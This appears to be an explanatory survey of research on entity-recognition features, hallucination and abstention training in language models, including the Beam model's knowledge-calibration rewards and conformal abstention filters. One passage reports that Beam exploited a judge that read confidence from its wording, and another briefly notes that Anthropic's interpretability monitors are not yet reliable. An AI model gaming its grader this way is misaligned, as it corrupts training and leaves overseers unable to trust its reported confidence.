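Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Testing a few names in one model can show that a mechanism exists, but not how many of Haiku's hallucinations it causes.

The replacement model also copies only the MLP layers. It takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so the graphs can't show why attention retrieves a fact in one case and not in another.

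It is also unclear whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of what it knows. It may just be estimating from a name's familiarity whether it is likely to have the answer. This estimate would usually be right, because models tend to have learned more about famous people, but it would be least useful for obscure facts about famous people.

### Entity recognition in Gemma and Llama

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the Gemma models about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. An item counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

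They then gave each feature a separation score. For a feature that detects unknown items, the score is the share of unknown items on which it was active minus the share of known ones, and for a feature that detects known items it is the reverse. An "unknown" feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find features that work for all four types of item, they took each feature's lowest score across the types and picked the features for which it was highest. The top "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the song title "Turquoise Submarine".

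To test whether these features affect refusals, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal vectors:

new vector = old vector + α × feature direction,

with α large enough to add about twice the vector's usual length. On 100 questions about unknown items, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

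Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before chat training, and the same features control refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore probably connected refusals to a recognition signal that already existed.

The experiments also show part of what Anthropic's graphs leave out. Geva and colleagues had traced how attention heads in older models extract the requested attribute. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the heads that do this attend less to the name, even when the name was well known. The feature therefore interferes with recall as well as promoting refusal.

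Asking the model directly whether it recognises a name was less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew an item, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown items.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Two studies from 2026 show how far recognition and accuracy can diverge. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity, and measured their performance by AUROC. This is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

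The probes separated famous from invented names before the models wrote anything, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. But when a strict judge graded the answers, the largest model was correct on all five attempts for only 19 of 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none. Some answers identified the athlete correctly but included invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

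The models also barely used the signal. They declined twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, although two thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented athletes. A recognition signal evidently doesn't produce refusals unless training connects the two. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar division among models asked about people. Some often decline when the name is unfamiliar, while others always write a confident biography.

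*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a larger study, tested twelve models with up to 14 billion parameters. Only Gemma-4-12B declined questions on its own. Adjusting the strength of a single familiarity direction could raise its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower its rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. The mechanism is therefore not limited to models from 2024.

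However, in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the signal separated real Polish names from invented ones but hardly varied with how popular the real ones were. Its correlation with Wikipedia page views was at most 0.11, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 in models trained further on Polish text. A signal that marks nearly all real names as familiar is of little use for detecting obscure ones. This is another reason good results on invented names, as in PhantomBench, may not carry over to rare real ones.

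### Is the signal about the answer or the question?

A probe can also do well by using clues in the question, such as a recent year. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) checked for this by comparing probes with classifiers given only the question and basic information about it, such as its topic.

Some of the questions were about obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, confidently named the wrong actor. It got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model was apparently responding to signs that a question was about recent events, not to gaps in its knowledge.

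On these questions, internal activity in Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether an answer would be right at most 3 percentage points better than the question alone did. The advantage was roughly 4 points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA, another trivia test, compared with 21 to 25 points on those tests for Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed about the same advantage as the smaller one. Kazei notes that Meta had trained Llama 3 models to decline questions that they answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That training could explain the difference, but the study didn't test this.

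Kazei also reports that steering Qwen3-1.7B's internal activity towards refusal made every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one. The others went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words had the same effect. An experiment that looks only at the first token can therefore overstate how much control a feature has. Anthropic's graph for Batkin traced only the first token, although Haiku's unaltered reply was a full refusal.

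Even a real signal may be detectable without access to a model's internals. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a very small Qwen3 model on 1,200 logic questions. The correct answer was "yes" for half of them, but the model answered "yes" to all of them. A probe of the model's internals separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, while the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. Correcting the model's bias towards "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the token probabilities was only 0.008.

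Logic questions don't depend on rare facts, so the gap could be larger for factual recall. But the pattern is probably common. Carmichael (2026) studied 14 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* and found that accounting for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the signal in probes. The rest depended on the model's architecture and training.

### Reasoning models

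Most experiments on name recognition use small models that answer immediately, and Brzezinka and Kazei both switched off Qwen3's reasoning. Experiments on reasoning mostly test instead for signs that a problem is unsolvable or that an error is coming.

A model's internal activity can indicate, though imperfectly, that a problem is unanswerable or that the model will get it wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* trained probes on pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems. The probes became more accurate as the models reasoned, mostly passing 80% by the end. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that internal activity at the first step of reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.787, whether the model would fail. The AUROC was 0.686 for a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1. The paper calls this signal diagnostic, not causal,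 so it may help detect errors but not prevent them.

Some of this may again reflect how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, found that early internal activity added little to predicting which questions a model would answer correctly once their difficulty was taken into account. It could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

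These results make it plausible that larger reasoning models also have signals that they don't know an answer. They don't show that such models refuse by default, as Haiku does, or that a familiar name suppresses the refusal in the same way.

### Is the signal reliable enough to use?

Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, that is active in text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as "His condition was not disclosed". When the model answered instead of declining, this feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

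To see what such a figure means in practice, suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and that a warning has to catch 160 of the wrong ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the number of false alarms is roughly as follows:

| Signal | AUROC | False alarms among 800 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty feature in Gemma 2B | 0.73 | 390 |
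| First step of reasoning | 0.79 | 310 |
| Best probe for right answers about famous Polish athletes | 0.93 | 85 |

A chatbot that declined whenever the first signal gave a warning would withhold nearly half of its right answers. The third signal would be much more useful, but its result is the best of a small and inconsistent set, and Brzezinka treats it as suggestive.

The signal would be easier to use if a warning triggered a search instead of a refusal. A false alarm would then waste only some time and money. But a warning based on familiarity alone would probably miss the question about Ishiguro's prize, because his name is familiar. Checks on finished answers are better suited to such cases. Brzezinka found that they predicted errors better on average than checks made before the model answers, though they cost more.

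Training data can also weaken the signal. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that strong spurious correlations (misleading patterns that link a clue to an answer) made models less likely to decline questions about unknown people and made methods for detecting hallucinations less effective.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic have since developed a more direct way to read internal activity, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train one copy of a model to describe an internal vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. They used this method on models including Claude Opus 4.6, which is much larger than Haiku. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a description such as "does not recognise this author" would still need checking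 by other means.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team's main concern is misbehaviour, such as unauthorised hacking, so Lindsey was not assessing how well they detect factual ignorance.

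## The Beam model: training a model to say it does not know

A model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway, as Brzezinka's Polish models nearly always did. To turn such a signal into "I don't know", developers have to train the model to use it. One of the more detailed public accounts of such training covers Beam, a model from the American company Reflection AI. The company released Beam in October 2026 to compete with the Chinese open models that many American businesses use, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

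Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model mainly for coding and other long tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection trained two versions from the same starting point, one for coding and reasoning and the other for safety, accuracy and conversation. Reflection then trained a final model to imitate both. About 3% of the second version's reinforcement learning tasks belonged to a category called knowledge calibration.

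### Questions from the model's own training text

Reflection generated short factual questions from web documents in Beam's training text, and Beam had to answer them without documents or search. One question was which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). Another was what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his studio in Greenwich Village (1948). Beam had probably seen each answer at least once, so the questions tested what it had retained.

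Filters removed questions that had a false premise, had several valid answers, had answers that change over time, or couldn't be answered from the source document. The company then checked the answer key by web search.

### Why the model needs examples first

Beam rarely abstained at first, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen something a model already does. Reflection describes this with an equation inspired by population genetics. If a share π of the model's replies show some behaviour, and L is the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π), then

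dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π),

where g measures how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. When half of the replies are abstentions, π(1 − π) is 0.25. When only 1% are, it is about 0.01, so L grows about 25 times more slowly.

The company therefore started by training Beam to imitate examples, about two thirds of them abstentions and one third correct answers. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam, because those from a different model would have reflected the limits of that model's knowledge. The earlier version answered each question 16 times at several levels of reasoning effort. The company kept an abstention only if the model had mostly abstained and never answered correctly, and a correct answer only if the model had mostly answered and never answered incorrectly.

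### One point, half a point or nothing

During reinforcement learning, a judge model compared each reply with the answer key. A correct answer scored 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering scored higher on average than abstaining only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Doubling these rewards and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, the scores used in AA-Omniscience.

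The training method compares each reply with the model's other replies to the same question. If 10 of 16 replies are wrong and 6 are abstentions, the average reward is 0.19, so each abstention earns 0.31 more than average and becomes more likely. If the 10 answers are right instead, the average is 0.81, so each abstention earns 0.31 less than average and becomes less likely. If all 16 replies earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

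Reflection therefore tried each candidate question 16 times and dropped it if all the replies received the same reward. It sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each, so that the model practised both answering and abstaining.

This balance matters because a fixed reward for abstaining could teach a model to give up on questions that it would sometimes get right. *KARL* (2026) points out that when none of the replies to a question is right, abstaining always gets the highest reward, and that these groups of replies have the most influence on what a model learns about abstention. *KARL* instead ties the reward to the model's knowledge, and has the model explore the limits of that knowledge before it learns when to abstain.

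Reflection had first tried a finer scale with five levels, taken from Microsoft AI (2026), which used it to train its model MAI-Thinking-1. A confident right answer earns the most, followed by a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The spacing of these rewards determines whether hedging is ever worthwhile. With evenly spaced rewards of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, it never beats both alternatives. With rewards of 1, 0.6, 0, −0.3 and −1, it is the best choice when the answer has between a 33% and a 64% chance of being right. (Both sets of values are only illustrations.)

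On this scale, the judge had to infer Beam's confidence from its wording, and Beam learned to exploit that. The company switched to three levels and told the judge to count a hedged answer as an abstention. "Possibly Wick Fowler, but I'm not sure" therefore earns half a point whether or not Fowler is the correct answer. This avoids penalizing tentative answers, which are appropriate in many other tasks, but it does not reward Beam for making them accurate.

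### Fewer wrong answers, but no new facts

Beam made confident errors less often as training progressed, while its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed about the same. Reflection concludes that the training changed when the model answers without changing its knowledge.

The training also reduced a problem seen in AbstentionBench, where reasoning models abstained too little. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained at low effort. Afterwards, it did so for 12%. The drop is large, though the two figures probably cover different sets of questions, since Beam abstained more often after training.

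On 600 public questions from AA-Omniscience, the version with knowledge calibration had an index of 10.7, the coding version 0.2 and the final model 11.3. The coding version can't serve as a baseline for knowledge calibration, because it differs from the calibrated version in much more than that part of training. With 600 questions, each index has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gap between 0.2 and 10.7 is probably real, but the gap between 10.7 and 11.3 could easily be luck. In the company's main comparison, Beam scored 10.8, third among the five open models with a published score.

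An index of 10.8 could come from 40% right and 29% wrong, or from 20% right and 9% wrong. Reflection warns that a single index can hide this difference, but its table of final results gives only the index.

### The trade-off between accuracy and abstention

A model that abstains more often gives fewer wrong answers, but it also loses some right ones. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions in five groups of 20, and that its chances of being right are 90%, 70%, 45%, 20% and 5%. If it can tell the groups apart, it can choose among these results:

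| Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average reward under Beam's scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best-known 20 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 0.58 |
| The best-known 40 | 32 | 8 | 60 | 0.62 |
| The best-known 60 | 41 | 19 | 40 | 0.61 |
| The best-known 80 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 0.55 |
| All 100 | 46 | 54 | 0 | 0.46 |

Declining the 20 hardest questions avoids 19 wrong answers and loses only one right answer. Declining the third group avoids 11 wrong answers but loses nine right ones, and declining the second group loses more right answers than wrong ones. Under Beam's scoring, the model does best by answering the 40 questions it is more likely to get right than wrong. With a higher penalty for wrong answers, it would do best by answering only 20.

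A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would have much worse options. If it declined 60 questions at random, it would answer about 18 of the other 40 correctly instead of 32. Changing the reward mostly moves a model from one row of the table to another. To get better options than the table offers, it has to learn more facts or get better at recognising which ones it knows.

### What the filters left out

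Every question in Beam's knowledge calibration had a fixed answer that someone had published. The training therefore covered obscure facts but not facts that are secret, undecided or never recorded. The filters would also have removed "Who won the 2019 Nobel Prize in Mathematics?" because of its false premise. They would have removed "Why did María Corina Machado win the Nobel?", asked in January 2026, if they treated it as time-sensitive.

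These questions don't suit the three-level reward. The best reply to the one about mathematics is that the prize doesn't exist, which is neither an abstention nor an answer that would be in an answer key. Microsoft AI did include questions with false premises when training MAI-Thinking-1, along with obscure questions and ordinary factual ones. Shi and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems suggests that even a small share of unanswerable questions can help.

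When preparing example conversations for another part of Beam's training, Reflection removed replies in which the model guessed at current information instead of admitting that it didn't know or had no search tool. But it also penalized unwarranted refusals when training the model to be helpful, which could push Beam back towards answering.

A model trained to abstain on obscure facts may also abstain when answers are missing for other reasons, but assuming so is risky. Kazei's small Qwen model declined only questions about recent events and none about obscure older facts, so a model can abstain on one kind of question and not the other.

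### "I am sure" and "I am unsure"

Training on examples alone is an older method. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a set of questions. They then trained it on the correct answer to each one, followed by "I am sure" if it had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not.

They tested this on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their measure, average precision, is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. On factual questions from subjects that weren't in the training set, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary training on the same questions. But the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, below its 78.1 after ordinary training.

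One weakness is that the "unsure" examples still contain the correct answer, so the model practises stating facts it didn't know. Reflection avoided this by using only answers Beam could already give. Unlike a reward, imitation also doesn't let developers set how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention.

### Conformal abstention and what it guarantees

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter between it and the user. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer this approach in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They think retraining can make models too cautious and may fit them too closely to the few tests that reward abstention.

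Their filter shows an answer only if its uncertainty score is at or below a cut-off, and otherwise replies "I don't know". A simple score is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to its own words. To set the cut-off, the developer has the model answer calibration questions with known answers and scores each reply. The developer then chooses what share of questions the system should answer and sets the cut-off so that about this share of the calibration replies falls below it.

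Suppose that there are n = 1,000 calibration questions, that the model gets c = 500 of them right, and that the system should answer at least 40%. The cut-off is then the 401st-lowest uncertainty score. If 350 of the 401 replies up to the cut-off are right, the method promises that

P(right, if answered) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n = 0.699/0.401 × 0.5 ≈ 87%.

Here 1 − α is the chosen 40%, and 1 − β is 350/501, roughly the share of right answers that pass the filter. The result is very close to 350/401, the share of passing calibration replies that are right. In effect, the formula applies this share to new questions with a small correction.

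The guarantee assumes that the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, as if someone had shuffled them together. If the developer calibrates the filter on trivia and users ask about drug doses, the 87% guarantee no longer applies. Even when the assumption holds, 87% is an average over questions, so the answers could be 95% right on geography and 70% right on law.

The derivation also has a gap. Xu and colleagues set the model's chance of being right equal to c/n, but exchangeability makes the two equal only on average over many calibration sets. In the example, c/n has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the promised figure could be somewhat too high.

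The guaranteed accuracy can also be low. If the uncertainty score had nothing to do with accuracy, about half of the answers that passed would be right, and the formula would guarantee only about 50%. Xu and colleagues improve the score by measuring how strongly the model's MLP layers change its internal vectors, on the theory that stored knowledge produces larger changes. Across six sets of questions, an average of 75% of the answers their method gave were right, a higher share than for the methods they compared it with.

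### Training the model or training a filter

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on Qwen3-14B. One used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to reply "IDK". The other kept the model fixed and trained a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was right.

They scored both with a confidence threshold τ. A right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer lost τ, and an abstention earned nothing, which gives the same incentives as the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. The results below combine thresholds of 65% and 85%. The training questions came from TriviaQA. The selector was not trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

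| | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Natural Questions: answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best of four kinds of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

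On TriviaQA, the selector let through more answers than the simple filter and made fewer errors. On Natural Questions, every method scored below zero, so a system that always declined to answer would have done better. The simple filter and the selector both used probabilities calibrated on TriviaQA, so their scores there show what can happen when new questions differ from the calibration questions.

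The automatic grading was strict. Terven and colleagues had a person, helped by suggestions from ChatGPT, review 62 replies that had been marked wrong, and 40 were right. They did not choose these replies at random, so the true error rates are unclear, but correcting the grades barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA.

The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show that any of the four kinds was best. They are also a poor guide to a method like Beam's, because each run used only 504 questions and began without examples of abstention. If every reply to a question attempts an answer, raising the penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so the model learns nothing from the higher penalty. Beam's initial examples of abstention make this less likely.

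A developer can use both retraining and a selector, since a selector can also check a model that has learned to abstain. Users of a retrained model need no extra software, which matters for an open model like Beam that people download and run themselves.

### A model trained not to remember names

Another way to prevent wrong recall is to leave most facts out of the model. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. The model could still learn how sentences and arguments work, but not who wrote what. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and the supplied documents with labels, then restores the names in the answer.

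Without documents, these models did about as well as random guessing on factual questions. When a search system supplied Wikipedia passages, a 1.7-billion-parameter version was more accurate than an otherwise identical ordinary model, by 44.9% to 35.7% on Natural Questions and 63.4% to 52.8% on TriviaQA. It also abstained more often, on 19% and 17% of the questions, compared with 11% and 10% for the ordinary model.

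The models were small and trained on relatively little text, so it's unclear whether this approach would work in a large chatbot. A model trained this way would also lack a lot of common knowledge and would need a search to name the author of *Emma*. It might have avoided ChatGPT's mistake about Machado, since it would have had no list of earlier winners to contradict the newspaper. But it would probably have accepted an invented newspaper passage just as readily.

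### Abstaining or giving a best guess

A model that is uncertain can decline to answer or give its best guess with a probability. Declining is safer when people will remember or copy the guess and forget that it was uncertain. It is also easier to train, because a judge can recognise "I don't know" more reliably than it can measure how much confidence a hedged answer expresses. Some guesses are also useless, such as a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

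The drawback is that "I don't know" leaves out whatever the model does know. Suppose it assigns a 45% probability to one name and 30% to another. Under Beam's reward, giving the first name gets an average reward of 0.45 and abstaining gets 0.5, so the model learns to abstain. If it gave both names with calibrated probabilities instead, a historian with access to an archive could check both and would have a 75% chance of finding the answer. Calibrated probabilities also let each user decide how much risk to accept.

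The case for giving probabilities is even stronger for undecided questions. Beam's reward has the same drawback here as Kalai and colleagues' thresholds, because no candidate for the Nobel Prize in Literature is likely to reach a 50% probability.

Training a model to give good probabilities can make its answers less accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several rewards. Rewarding the model only for a good Brier score cut the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 31% to 0.6%. A logarithmic reward had a similar effect.

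The likely reason is that a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it scores worse. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states q, its expected reward becomes q − q(1 − q) = q², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. In the same experiment, the best modified reward raised accuracy to 72% with a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 44% and 0.46 for a reward for right answers alone.

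Commercial models still have trouble reporting doubt. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more, so a more accurate model isn't always better at admitting doubt. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than its predecessor.

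A reply can also admit ignorance and still offer a guess, such as "I don't know, but my best guess is Wick Fowler, at about 40%." Beam's judge would probably count this as an abstention and give it half a point, the same as if Beam had said 5% or named somebody else. To train Beam to give reliable percentages, the reward would also have to depend on whether the guess was right.
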